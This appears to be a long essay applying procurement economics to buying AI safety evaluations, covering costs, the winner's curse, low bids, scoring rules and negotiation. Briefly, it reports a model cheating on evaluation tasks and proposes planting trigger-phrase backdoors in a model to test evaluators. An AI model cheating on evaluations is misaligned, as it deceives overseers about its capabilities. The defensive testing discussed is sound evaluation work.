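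Broader tests of AI agents cost more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Repeating everything eight times to measure the models' consistency would have cost around $320,000. In another project, costs for identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agents were set up. Spending more didn't reliably improve results. On one set of web tasks, a combination of model and software that cost $1,577 solved 40%, while another that cost $171 solved 42%.

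According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, testing new capabilities thoroughly and on time may cost millions of dollars a year, but those capabilities will probably become much cheaper to run soon afterwards. A buyer that needs an answer before a model's release can't wait for the lower price.

People can cost far more than computing. Hugging Face estimates that running a model once through RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, costs $140 to $840 in hardware time. METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts for comparison, each limited to eight hours, which adds up to as much as 568 hours of skilled work. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at the edge of their ability for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. If a test needs new human results for comparison, most of the money will probably go to paying people.

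The time needed to check for cheating is especially hard to predict because it depends on how many of a model's successes look suspicious. Human review roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Discarding the affected attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A tester on a fixed fee would have had to write new tasks at its own expense or report a less precise result.

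The winning tester would bear much of this cost. A buyer can keep some of it out of the bids by supplying the computing power itself, as some developers do, or by agreeing to share overruns.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a test will cost any tester £600,000, but nobody knows this. Each tester makes an honest estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between £400,000 and £800,000. The estimates are right on average, but the average lowest estimate is £500,000 with three testers and £440,000 with nine.

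If three testers each bid their estimate plus £50,000 for profit, the winner bids £550,000 on average and loses £50,000. With nine testers, the average loss is £110,000. This is the *winner's curse*. The buyer picks the tester with the most optimistic estimate, even when every tester has estimated carefully.

A careful tester therefore works out what the job would cost if its own estimate turned out to be the lowest, because it will only win in that case. Let e be the largest possible error, here £200,000, and n the number of testers. On average, n estimates divide the range of possible estimates into n + 1 equal gaps, so the lowest lies one gap above the bottom of the range. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, give the correction that the tester should add to its estimate:

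e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This comes to £100,000 with three testers and £160,000 with nine, which is how far the lowest estimate is below the true cost on average.

The tester also adds a margin for profit. If every tester bids as well as it can against the others, the margin is very nearly 2e/(n + 1), the average gap between the lowest estimate and the second lowest.

| Number of testers | Average lowest estimate | Correction | Profit margin | Average winning bid |
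|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £500,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £700,000 |
| 9 | £440,000 | £160,000 | £40,000 | £640,000 |
| 18 | £421,000 | £179,000 | £21,000 | £621,000 |

As the number of testers grows, the correction rises and the margin falls. When errors are evenly spread, the two changes cancel out, so a tester that estimates £500,000 should bid £700,000 whether it has two rivals or eight. The buyer still pays less with more testers, because the winner makes less profit.

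If errors in the cost estimates follow other patterns, adding rivals may increase each tester's correction by more than it reduces the margin, and each tester then bids higher. If this effect is strong enough, the winning bid also rises, so the buyer pays more because more testers took part.

### Do real bidders allow for it?

Dyer and colleagues ran an experiment with economics students and with construction executives who averaged more than 20 years in the industry. Four people at a time bid for a job that would cost between $50 and $250. Each saw a private estimate of the cost that could be wrong by up to $6, $12 or $24, depending on the round. The lowest bidder received the amount they bid and paid the true cost.

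If the executives had bid as the theory recommends, the winner would have made about $5.40 a round. Instead, the winner lost about $1 on average, and two-thirds of the winning bids were below the level needed to break even. The executives did no better than the students. When the researchers increased the number of bidders to seven, the executives raised their bids slightly, but not enough, and their losses grew.

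The bidders in the experiment ran successful businesses, so they must have been avoiding losses from bidding too low at work. Dyer and colleagues think they relied on rules of thumb from long experience of a particular market, which were no use in the laboratory. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, a later study, adds that building contractors have ways to escape the consequences of a bid that was too low. Contractors' own costs also differ, which explains part of the spread in their bids, so the lowest bidder may simply have the lowest costs.

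Dyer and colleagues expect the winner's curse to be strongest in markets that are new or where bidders come and go. AI safety testing is new, and even its experienced firms have to price work on models unlike any they have tested before.

Experienced firms may bid higher to allow for the winner's curse, in which case more competition could raise prices. The best-known evidence comes from *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse* (Hong and Shum, 2002), which studied bids for New Jersey state road-building contracts. Because Hong and Shum could see the bids but not the firms' costs, they built a model in which each cost had a private part and a common part. They used the bids to estimate how much each part mattered, then simulated auctions with different numbers of bidders. In a large subset of the auctions, the median cost to the state rose as the number of bidders increased.

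It is uncertain how much the median cost rises with more bidders. In an early draft, which used data from 1989 to 1997, Hong (2000) reported that going from three bidders to six raised it by about 30%. In a later draft, Hong and Shum (2001) put the figure at about 15%. The estimate halved between drafts, so it probably depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the model. Hong (2000) also found that the costs of highway work were almost entirely common to all bidders, while a substantial part of bridge repair costs was specific to each bidder. For the median bidder, the simulated mark-up rose from 50% with two bidders to more than 70% with ten.

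In 1992 British Columbia introduced wage rules for public construction, which reduced firms' shared uncertainty about what they would have to pay. In *Labor Market Regulation and the Winner's Curse*, Bilginsoy examined bids for school projects from 1989 to 1995 and found that more competition was associated with higher bids before the rules and lower bids afterwards. Other things may have changed at the same time, but this pattern fits the theory of the winner's curse.

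Somaini found that four of the five largest road builders in Michigan did not bid lower on projects next to a competitor's plant, although a nearby competitor has lower transport costs and should be harder to beat. This is also consistent with firms worrying about winning jobs that well-placed rivals didn't want.

The winner's curse may also discourage firms from bidding at all. *Winner's Curse and Entry in Highway Procurement* (De Silva and Rosa, 2025) models bridge contracts in Oklahoma, where firms must spend money estimating a job before they can bid. In its simulations, removing the uncertainty that causes the curse increases the number of firms bidding on a typical project by 4.6% and reduces the lowest bid by 4.4%. The state could also have saved 3.4% by auctioning the right to bid and admitting only three firms.

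Buyers of AI tests would be wrong to start turning bidders away because of this evidence. Currier (2025), in *Competition and the Cost of U.S. Infrastructure*, studied 1.3 million bids from U.S. state highway auctions between 2002 and 2024 and found that an extra bidder lowered the winning bid by about 10% on average. Some projects attract more bidders than others, so Currier isolated the effect of competition by using the arrival of firms from other states and their distance from each project.

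Half of those auctions had three bidders or fewer, as did Britain's chemistry and biology tests. With so few bids, a buyer probably has more to gain from another competitor than to lose from the winner's curse. But an eighteenth bidder adds little competition, and the lowest of eighteen estimates is likely to be far too low. The buyer can reduce that error without excluding anyone, by giving all the bidders better information.

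### Telling bidders more

Milgrom and Weber proved in 1982 that a policy of publishing what the seller knows can't lower the expected price in a first-price auction, and may raise it. *The Impact of Public Information on Bidding in Highway Procurement Auctions* (De Silva, Dunne and colleagues, 2005) applies the result to procurement, where the same policy by the buyer should lower the expected price or leave it unchanged. Better information makes the cost more predictable, so testers need a smaller correction. It also makes each tester's private estimate less valuable, so the winner earns less from it.

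In the earlier example, suppose the buyer publishes pilot test results that reduce the largest error in the testers' cost estimates from £200,000 to £50,000. With three careful testers, the average winning bid falls from £700,000 to £625,000.

The policy works differently on testers that ignore the winner's curse. If they add £50,000 to their estimates, the policy raises the average winning bid from £550,000 to £625,000. The buyer pays more, but the winning tester makes a profit of £25,000 instead of a loss of £50,000. Winning bids also rose among the construction executives when Dyer and colleagues announced the highest private estimate. The average rise over 11 rounds was $2.91, whereas the theory predicted a fall of $1.60.

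Until November 1999, it was a felony for an Oklahoma official to reveal the state engineers' estimate of a project's cost before bidding. By April 2000, the state had made those estimates public. De Silva and colleagues compared more than 13,000 bids in Oklahoma and neighbouring parts of Texas, which had published its estimates throughout. After the change, the average bid in Oklahoma fell by about 5% relative to Texas, but the change in winning bids was not statistically significant.

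The effect was larger where firms shared more uncertainty. In bridge work, where a firm may not know the condition of the soil until it digs, average bids fell by 9.6%. Winning bids fell by a similar amount, though the evidence for that is weaker. Asphalt work, which is more predictable, showed no effect. Bids also moved closer together, as expected if the estimates had corrected some of the worst guesses.

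For an AI test, the most useful information would be a record of earlier work showing how many tokens each attempt used, whether scores were still rising when the tester stopped, how many attempts the tester had to check by hand and how long this took. A budget figure is less useful. The £950,000 that DSIT advertised for chemistry and biology tests was also the recorded value of the winning contract, so a budget may give bidders a target. It can also be a poor guide to the final price, as when DSIT doubled its £2.5 million estimate for cyber and autonomy tests. De Silva and colleagues note that American officials once advised states to keep their estimates secret because publishing them could help firms rig bids, though they knew of no bid-rigging prosecutions over Oklahoma's road auctions in the period they studied.

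Secrecy about unreleased models makes the remedy harder to use. The buyer often cannot publish how the model behaved in a pilot, and sometimes cannot say that the model exists. A government buyer may not have the information, because the developer controls access.

Publishing results from an older model instead can lead bidders to underestimate the cost of testing a newer one. Newer models tend to make better use of large computing budgets, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than the public models before it. Bidders would need to treat the older figures as a minimum.

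The buyer could instead show the pilot results to a shortlist of testers under a confidentiality agreement. It would have to show all of them the same material, because a partial release could make the problem worse. Suppose one tester has already worked on the model for the developer. It can't share what it learned, but it can use it to price its own bid. A rival without that information will win mostly when the better-informed tester has seen a reason to bid high. A sensible rival would therefore bid cautiously or not at all, leaving the better-informed tester with little competition.

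OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the tokens, attempts, time and money that a test used. If testers routinely published these figures, later contracts would be easier to price, but developers would have to allow it. METR could freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that relied only on information that had become public, but OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on anything else.

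### Bidding low and walking away

A tester that understands the true cost may still bid below it if someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a job is equally likely to cost £400,000 or £800,000, and the tester will find out which soon after it starts. A tester that always finishes its contracts must be paid at least £600,000 to break even on average.

Now suppose a small company has only £50,000 to lose and will close if the job turns out expensive. At a price of £450,000, it makes £50,000 half the time and loses £50,000 the other half. It can therefore underbid the more reliable tester by £150,000 and still expect to break even. The buyer gets a cheap test half the time, but otherwise it has no test and must find another tester, perhaps with the model's release only days away.

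Economists have studied the same problem in auctions where buyers can default. Zheng (2001), in *High Bids and Broke Winners*, showed that when borrowing is cheap, the bidder with the least money of its own can bid most aggressively and win. Board (2007), in *Bidding into the Red*, found that when bidders have limited liability, second-price auctions lead to higher prices and more bankruptcies than first-price auctions. In procurement, this means lower prices and more abandoned jobs. A bidder that can walk away gains from uncertainty, because it keeps the profit from a good outcome and escapes part of the loss from a bad one. The second-price rule adds uncertainty about how much the winner will be paid.

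An AI tester that has bid too low may not need to abandon the contract. A builder that has underbid for a bridge still has to make it stand up, but a tester can run fewer attempts, stop raising the token budget or check fewer records for cheating, and still deliver a report on time without the buyer necessarily noticing. A low bid is therefore more likely to lead to a weak test than an abandoned one, and this can happen whether the bidder was dishonest or just careless in estimating the cost.

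### Bidding low to win later work

A tester may also accept a loss on one job to win later ones. Suppose the first test costs £500,000, and the winner can expect three follow-up contracts that each bring £60,000 of profit, because it will already know the buyer's systems. Testers competing for this advantage would be willing to bid as little as £320,000 for the first job.

*Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981) attributes low first-year audit fees to competition for later profits. Clients find it costly to replace an auditor that knows their accounts, so the auditor can later charge more than its costs. Auditors compete for those profits by accepting a loss on the first audit. Regulators worried that an auditor would favour the client in order to recover this loss. DeAngelo argued that the loss is already in the past and shouldn't affect the auditor's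 decisions, and that the danger to its independence comes from the future profits it would lose if the client dismissed it.

Banning low first bids would do little to protect the tester's independence. If a developer chooses the tester for each new model, the tester has the same reason to please the developer whether its first bid was £320,000 or £500,000, because the £180,000 of later profit is the same either way. A buyer could reduce that profit by owning the test materials and the records of earlier work, which would make it cheaper for a new tester to take over.

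Low first bids can also badly mislead outsiders who use published contract awards to estimate costs. Rethink Priorities won a £545,000 contract from Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2024 and a £5 million one the following July. Nothing suggests that it bid below cost for the smaller job, but a tester has good reason to do so when follow-up work can be nine times as large.

### Skewed prices for separate items

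Some buyers ask for a price per unit of each kind of work, choose the lowest total based on estimated quantities, and then pay for the quantities actually used. A bidder that thinks an estimate is wrong can raise its price for work it expects to exceed the estimate and cut its price for the rest.

Suppose a buyer estimates that a job needs 300 days of writing tasks and 100 days of checking results, and that either kind of work costs a tester £1,000 a day. One tester bids £1,000 a day for both, which comes to £400,000. Another expects the model to cheat a lot, which would mean more checking, so it bids £800 a day for writing and £1,500 for checking. It wins with a total of £390,000. If the checking takes 300 days, the buyer pays the winner £690,000, while the losing tester would have charged £600,000.

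Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, found that bidders did the equivalent when buying timber. The Forest Service compared bids using its own estimates of the amount of each species in a forest, but charged the winner for the amount it cut. Bidders offered high prices for species that the Forest Service had overestimated, since they would have to buy less of them than it expected. They had evidently learned from their own inspections about errors in the official estimates. Competition among bidders with similar information removed much of the profit from this tactic.

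Currier summarises similar evidence from American road building and concludes that prices for individual items are an unreliable guide to their cost. The same caution applies when a buyer asks testers to break down their bids into computing, task writing and checking. The breakdown is more informative if payment doesn't depend on it. If the buyer does pay by the unit, it needs realistic estimates of quantities, and it should work out what each bid would cost if the amount of checking doubled or the token budget rose tenfold.

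### What to do about a suspiciously low bid

Procurement law usually lets a buyer question or reject an abnormally low bid. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, the buyer must give the supplier a chance to show that it can do the work for the price before rejecting the bid. This protects efficient firms, such as a tester that can bid low because it already owns suitable tasks. But to judge whether a bid is too low, the buyer must know roughly what the work should cost, and AI testing has few established prices to compare.

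Italy tried to avoid such judgements with a formula. For many public works contracts, officials automatically excluded bids that were too far below an average of the bids, then chose the lowest of the rest. This deters reckless offers, but it rewards firms for guessing what others will bid instead of working out their own costs. Firms can also coordinate their bids to move the average.

*Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2014) examines what happened when Italian authorities switched to ordinary first-price auctions. Winning bids fell, but contractors' performance also tended to get worse, with more delays and larger payments beyond the agreed price. Authorities could limit these problems by examining low bids before awarding the contract, though this took time and staff. Later costs to the authority therefore offset part of the apparent saving from a low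 bid.

A *performance bond* puts more of that cost on the bidder. A bank or insurer promises to pay the buyer if the supplier fails to finish, then recovers what it can from the supplier. For the company with £50,000 to lose, a bond that raised its possible loss to £200,000 would also raise its break-even bid to £600,000, the same as the reliable tester's. The bank would examine the company's finances before it agreed, which is useful screening. But many AI testers are small nonprofits that might struggle to get a bond, and excluding them could leave the buyer with only large consultancies.

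A bond also doesn't protect the buyer from a tester that finishes the job badly. For AI tests, the buyer would learn more by asking each bidder how many attempts it has priced, what token limit it will use, what it will do if scores are still rising at that limit, and how many hours it has allowed for checking. Suppose one tester bids £450,000 with 10 million tokens per attempt and another bids £600,000 with 100 million. These are different tests, and the buyer can't tell which is better value until it specifies the same minimum effort for both.

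## How much should price count against quality?

When bids promise different amounts of work, the cheapest may not be the best value. A buyer can score each bid on quality and price, then combine the scores using a *scoring rule*, the formula that determines the winner. The rule sets how much more the buyer will pay for a better test, even if the buyer has never worked out that amount.

### A worked example

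Suppose two testers bid for an evaluation. Tester A scores 90 out of 100 for quality and asks for £1 million. Tester B scores 70 and asks for £600,000. One common formula for price marks divides the lowest price by each bidder's price and multiplies by 100, so A gets 60 and B gets 100.

With the weights from Britain's cyber and autonomy contract (70% quality, 20% price and 10% social value), A earns 63 points for quality and 12 for price, while B earns 49 and 20. A leads by 75 to 69 and wins if the two get equal marks for social value. If the buyer weights quality and price at 50% each, B wins by 85 to 75.

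How much price matters in practice depends on the spread of marks as well as the weights. If assessors give nearly every bidder between 60 and 80 for quality, while price marks range from 20 to 100, then under the British weights quality can separate two bids by at most 14 points and price by up to 16.

Now suppose tester C offers a nearly worthless test, with a quality mark of 5, for £200,000. C's price becomes the lowest, so A's price marks drop to 20 and B's to 33. With equal weights, A wins with 55 points, C gets 52.5 and B gets 51.7. B was winning before C entered, and neither A nor B has changed its bid since.

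This happens because C's bid changes how many points a pound is worth. B's lower price gave it a 20-point advantage over A when B was the cheapest, but now gives it less than seven. A's better quality is worth ten points in both cases. C also came close, and would have won the contract with 11 quality marks instead of 5.

Researchers call a change of winner like this *rank reversal*. *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders* (Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues, 2022) tested for it in 303 Dutch tenders. Adding invented losing bids to tenders with no minimum quality standard changed the winner in about one in five. Under a curved price formula, removing real losing bids changed the winner in about one in 40. The first figure shows how fragile the results were, but the second is a better guide to how often a real losing bid decides a tender. Reversals were more common when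 there were more bidders and when prices were more widely spread.

The Swedish Competition Authority (2009) was less worried about most tenders, but it found many in which a tiny change to an irrelevant bid could alter the ranking. Portugal bans public buyers from marking prices relative to other bids, while South Africa requires this when a public buyer uses several criteria.

A bidder could also exploit the formula by asking a friendly firm to submit C's bid. Monckton Chambers' *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015), a barristers' article with a similar example, points out that the displaced bidder might argue that the low bid shouldn't have counted because it was abnormally low or fell below a quality threshold.

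### Putting a price on a quality mark

The buyer can avoid rank reversal by scoring price on an absolute scale published before anyone bids. Suppose a price of £200,000 earns 100 marks, and each further £10,000 loses one mark, down to zero at £1.2 million. A then gets 20 price marks, B gets 60 and C gets 100, whoever else bids.

| Tester | Quality mark | Price | Relative marks, A and B only | Relative marks, with C | Absolute scale |
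|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | £1 million | 75 | **55** | 55 |
| B | 70 | £600,000 | **85** | 51.7 | **65** |
| C | 5 | £200,000 | – | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The last three columns give total scores under equal weights, with the winner in bold. On the absolute scale, B wins with or without C.

The absolute scale also shows how much the buyer will pay for quality. With equal weights, a quality mark is worth £10,000, the same as a price mark. A's 20 extra quality marks are therefore worth £200,000, but A costs £400,000 more, so it loses. With 70% on quality and 20% on price, a quality mark is worth £35,000 and A's extra marks are worth £700,000, so it wins. An official who can't choose between percentages may find it easier to decide whether A's better test is worth another £400,000.

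To set the scale, the buyer needs to know roughly what tests cost. A scale built around DSIT's estimate for its cyber and autonomy contract might have been useless, since the award was twice the estimate.

Another method is to divide each bid's price by its quality marks. B costs about £8,600 per mark, A about £11,100 and C £40,000, so B wins. The UK government's *Bid Evaluation guidance note* (2021) covers this method, and the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, in *Evaluating price in tenders*, interprets British guidance as ending relative price marks. Other bids can't affect a bid's ratio, but the method treats a test with twice the marks as worth exactly twice as much. A £150,000 bid with 20 quality marks would beat B, although a safety test that poor might be worth nothing. A buyer using this method therefore also needs to set a minimum quality mark.

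Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij compared 38 formulas in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* and found that the choice of formula critically affects who wins.

### Why a buyer might under-reward quality

*Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) shows that a buyer can do better by committing to a scoring rule that gives quality less credit than the buyer thinks it deserves than by using a rule that matches the buyer's own preferences. Efficient testers have their biggest cost advantage in high-quality work, and a generous reward for quality lets them turn that advantage into profit.

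Suppose an efficient tester can do a basic test for £400,000 or a careful one for £500,000. An inefficient tester would need £500,000 for the basic test or £800,000 for the careful one. The careful test is worth £320,000 more to the buyer than the basic one. Each bid's score is a bonus for a careful test, if the tester offers one, minus the price. The highest-scoring bid wins, and the buyer pays the winner the price at which its score would equal the runner-up's.

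If the bonus is the full £320,000, both kinds of tester offer the careful test. An efficient tester competing against an inefficient one wins and receives £800,000. If the buyer cuts the bonus to £200,000, the inefficient tester does better by offering the basic test for £500,000. The efficient tester still offers the careful test but receives £700,000, so the buyer gets the same test for £100,000 less.

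When both testers are inefficient, the lower bonus leaves the buyer £20,000 worse off, because the buyer gets a basic test for £500,000 instead of a careful one for £800,000. When both are efficient, nothing changes. If each tester is equally likely to be efficient or inefficient, the buyer gains £45,000 on average.

That gain depends on how much the buyer values the careful test. If it were worth £1 million more than the basic one, the same cut in the bonus would cost the buyer £125,000 on average, because the buyer would sometimes get only the basic test. A buyer that expects a missed danger to do great harm should therefore hesitate to cut the quality bonus to save on fees.

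The buyer also has to stick to its rule, even when two inefficient testers offer basic tests and it would gladly pay another £300,000 for a careful one. If testers expect it to reopen the terms, they will bid accordingly and the saving may disappear. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, note that public buyers can often commit more easily because the law binds them to the published rule. A private company could commit by signing a contract with the bidders beforehand and letting an outsider audit the result.

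*Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024) finds that Che's result also changes when every bidder bears some costs whether or not it wins. The best rule may then reward quality more or less than Che's analysis suggests.

### What scoring can do when quality is measurable

Testers can differ in several ways at once. One may run simple tests cheaply but charge a lot for each human trial, while another has high fixed costs and cheap access to volunteers. Asker and Cantillon show that a buyer can still compare them with a single number. Let φ(Q) be the value in pounds that the scoring rule gives to quality Q, and c(Q) the tester's cost of supplying it. Each tester chooses the quality that makes

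φ(Q) − c(Q)

as large as possible, and the result is the most it could offer the buyer without making a loss. Competition then works as it does in an ordinary price auction, with this number in place of the tester's cost. For this to hold, testers' costs must be independent and a pound must always carry the same weight in the rule. The lowest-price formula in the worked example fails the second condition, but a straight-line absolute scale meets it as long as bids stay within its range.

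Asker and Cantillon also prove that scoring is better for the buyer than setting a minimum standard and taking the lowest price. Under a minimum standard, every tester delivers exactly the minimum, even one that could do much more for a little extra money. Asker and Cantillon (2010) found that scoring often comes close to the best possible procedure.

By 2003, 38 US states used a rule like this, called "A+B bidding", on large road projects where time was critical. They added a charge to each bid for every day the work would take, based on the cost of the delay to drivers. A buyer of AI tests could similarly give credit for a higher token limit, more human experts or more hours spent checking for cheating.

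These proofs assume that the contract can specify quality and that a court could tell whether the tester delivered it. A token limit meets those conditions, but skill at elicitation largely doesn't. Asker and Cantillon warn that a contract covering only some aspects of quality can create perverse incentives. A tester that earns marks for using more tokens might spend them all on a badly designed setup.

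### When the cheapest tester is the worst

Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, model sellers who know the quality of their product and a buyer who can neither see it beforehand nor prove in court that it was poor. Better sellers have higher costs, so the worst seller can afford to bid lowest and wins a price auction.

The buyer may do better to put the sellers in some order and make the first a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a fixed price. If that seller refuses, the buyer makes an offer to the next. This gives up the benefit of competition, but it stops low-quality sellers from winning just because they are cheap.

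In the earlier example of two testers with costs between £400,000 and £1 million, the buyer pays £800,000 on average in a second-price auction, and the winner's costs average £600,000. If the buyer instead picks a tester at random and offers it £1 million, the tester always accepts, and its costs average £700,000. The buyer therefore pays £200,000 more on average for a tester whose costs are £100,000 higher. The fixed offer is worthwhile only if each extra pound of the tester's costs adds more than £2 to the value of the test.

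Suppose each extra pound a tester spends on a test adds £3 to its value to the buyer, and a test that costs the tester £600,000 is worth £1.2 million to the buyer. The buyer gains an average of £400,000 from the auction and £500,000 from the fixed offer. If five testers compete, the average gain from the auction falls to £300,000, because the price drops but the winner is likely to be even worse. The gain from the fixed offer stays the same.

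The economist Kun Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, restates Manelli and Vincent's general condition. Let v(c) be the value of a test from a tester with cost c, F(c) the chance that a tester's cost is below c, and f(c) the density of testers at that cost. The buyer needs to know whether

v(c) − c − F(c)/f(c)

rises or falls as c increases. The last term reflects the extra profit that cheaper testers can demand when the buyer is willing to hire more expensive ones. If the expression falls throughout, a second-price auction with a suitable reserve price is best. If it rises throughout, the buyer should abandon price competition and choose at random among testers that look alike. When costs are evenly spread, this is the £2 rule from the example.

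Between those cases, the best procedure may be an auction with a minimum price. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) proposes a "lowball lottery auction", in which nobody may bid below a published floor. Very cheap suppliers have to bid the floor price, and the buyer draws lots if several do. More expensive suppliers still compete on price, and low quality is less of a worry among them.

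Lopomo and colleagues use data from Italian public works to estimate that this auction would have improved the buyer's result by about 15% over an ordinary first-price auction if cheapness and poor performance were as closely linked as their model allows. If the link were about half as strong, the gain would have been around 2.5%. They offer these figures as an illustration, not as policy advice.

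### Does AI safety testing fit those conditions?

A buyer of AI safety testing often can't tell whether a reassuring result reflects a safe system or a weak test. The buyer can check some parts of the work, such as how many attempts the tester made, but those records don't show whether a better team would have found more problems.

The link between low cost and low quality is less certain. Expert time and computing cost money, so a very cheap bid may well mean limited testing. But a tester that already owns good tasks can be cheaper and better than a newcomer. Higher spending also doesn't guarantee better work, as shown by the web tasks that Hugging Face described. A general consultancy may charge more than a specialist and know less about language models.

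Choosing a tester at random would be a poor substitute for finding out who is good. At best, the buyer would get an average tester, and the average could be low if many firms from outside the field apply. A guaranteed high price would attract even more of them. Lopomo and colleagues leave out how their rules affect which firms apply, and this could matter a great deal in AI safety testing, where there are few specialists and many consultancies in related fields.

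Their paper also says a buyer should use scoring rules if it can write quality into the contract. For AI tests, the buyer could score the parts it can specify and use evidence about the tester's ability for the rest. A firm floor price makes more sense when the buyer has little such evidence and good reason to think the cheapest bidders are the weakest.

### Measuring a tester's quality before the award

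Assessors' marks are estimates, so a scoring rule can reward a bidder whose quality was overestimated by chance. Suppose 18 equally good testers each deserve 70 marks for quality, but each mark is wrong by a random amount of up to 15 in either direction. The highest mark will average about 83. If the scoring rule values each mark at £35,000, the buyer could pay about £470,000 extra for a tester no better than the others. Giving price more weight would reduce this risk, but it would also help weak testers that bid low. Better evidence about quality would reduce the risk without helping weak testers.

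A buyer can start judging a tester's quality by reading its earlier reports and asking whether anyone later found something it had missed. But developers often control what testers may publish, so a good tester may have little to show. References from developers also need care, because a developer may recommend a tester that was easy to deal with. Strict demands for previous contracts would keep out new organisations, which have no record.

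**Staff credentials** are quick to check. A doctorate in virology shows that someone can judge a biology answer, though not that they can get the best performance out of a model. Bidders may also list famous experts who then do little of the work. To reduce this risk, the contract can name key staff and require the buyer's approval to replace them.

A paid trial shows more directly what a team can do. The buyer could ask four shortlisted testers to get the best results they can from the same public model, on the same tasks and with the same token limit. Paying each tester £20,000 would cost £80,000, about 8% of a £950,000 contract. The highest score shouldn't automatically win, because some of the model's successes may come from cheating. The buyer needs experts to read the transcripts and see which testers noticed any cheating. If the trials are unpaid, small groups may be unable to take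 part.

The buyer can plant flaws in a model to compare what each tester finds with a known answer. For example, it could train an openly available model to help with dangerous requests that contain a certain phrase, then ask each tester to find the problem. Suppose a good tester has an 80% chance of finding each flaw and a weak one has a 40% chance. If the buyer plants five separate flaws and testers must find at least four to pass, a good tester passes 74% of the time and a weak one 9%. If a third of the shortlisted testers are good, about four-fifths of those that pass will be good.

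If the buyer tests bidders on models with planted flaws, it should also include a model without one, to catch testers that report flaws in every model. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so passing is stronger evidence of basic competence than of an ability to find new dangers. Passing also doesn't show how hard the team will work after it wins the contract, so the buyer needs to check that separately.

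### Do tenders reward skill at paperwork?

Critics of public tendering complain that it rewards skill at writing bids. A large consultancy has staff who write bids for a living, while a team of ten biologists may never have written one. If assessors see only documents, they may give high marks to a polished account of methods that the bidder hardly understands.

The contracts awarded so far don't show how much price should count against quality. Deloitte won Britain's open competition for chemistry and biology tests, while specialists led by FAR.AI won the European Commission's equivalent lot. Without seeing the losing bids, outsiders can't tell whether either buyer passed over a better tester.

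However, the forms help guard against favouritism. Officials and testers in a small field often know one another, and published criteria make it harder for an official to give the work to a friend and justify the choice on quality. Open Contracting Partnership's *Inform the market*, a guide for public buyers, advises them to choose unbiased criteria that are relevant to the outcome they want. Under EU rules, public buyers should publish their criteria and the weight of each, which lets losing bidders check the decision against them.

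*Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* shows that, in theory, favouring a bidder can be the buyer's best policy when avoiding duplicated costs matters more than always finding the most suitable supplier. But a losing tester would have trouble telling that policy from ordinary cronyism.

A buyer can keep formal criteria and still ask for less writing. It could limit the written bid to a few pages, treat legal and security requirements as pass or fail, and base most of the quality marks on a trial in which testers look for planted flaws. It can set the pass mark in advance and afterwards show rejected testers which flaws they missed, though it will then need new flaws for the next competition.

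## When is it better to negotiate with one tester than to invite bids?

Scoring rules and trials only help a buyer that has several testers to compare. Many buyers of AI safety tests consider only one. AI companies usually invite a tester they already know, and DSIT has made several direct awards. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on how much a rival bid would have saved and how much talking with one tester improves the test.

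### What a second bidder is worth

In *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, Bulow and Klemperer (1996) proved that a simple auction with one extra bidder beats the best possible negotiation without that bidder. They wrote about selling companies, but noted that in procurement, too, inviting bids leads to lower average prices than negotiating with fewer suppliers.

Suppose the test is worth £1 million to the buyer and the testers' costs are, as before, spread evenly between £400,000 and £1 million. If the buyer deals with one tester, its best strategy is a take-it-or-leave-it offer of £700,000. The tester accepts half the time, so the buyer gains £150,000 on average. With two testers and an open auction, the buyer always gets the test and pays £800,000 on average. It therefore gains an average of £200,000 without bargaining.

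The proof uses the expression from Manelli and Vincent's condition, with F and f as before but a fixed value V for the test:

m(c) = V − c − F(c)/f(c)

If a tester with the highest possible cost makes no profit, the buyer's average gain equals the average m of the tester that gets the job, counting m as zero if nobody does. In the example, m is £1.4 million minus twice the tester's cost, so it is evenly spread between −£600,000 and £600,000.

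With the best offer to one tester, the buyer gets the test only when m is positive, so the buyer gets the larger of m and zero. The cheaper of two testers wins the auction, so there the buyer gets the larger of two values of m. The second tester's m averages V minus the highest possible cost, and that difference is zero here. The buyer therefore still gets the larger of two numbers, but the auction replaces the fixed zero with the second tester's m, which averages zero and is often much higher.

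The theorem assumes that the testers have the same range of possible costs, care only about average profit, and have independent information about costs. It also assumes that m falls as cost rises. Another version allows the testers' estimates to be related, but it excludes some unusual forms of negotiation. The most important assumption for AI testing is that the extra bidder is "serious", meaning that its cost never exceeds what the test is worth to the buyer. A consultancy that can't do the work adds no competition. In this example, the auction is better only if the second tester has at least a 75% chance of being serious.

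If the test is worth £1.6 million or more to the buyer, its best offer to a lone tester is the full £1 million, because a lower offer would not save enough to justify the risk of refusal. Adding a serious rival would then save the buyer £200,000 on average.

Bulow and Klemperer also considered a bidder that offers good terms only if nobody else can bid. Under their assumptions, a seller who could still hold an auction should reject the offer. A buyer of tests should be equally suspicious of a discount offered only if it doesn't contact other testers.

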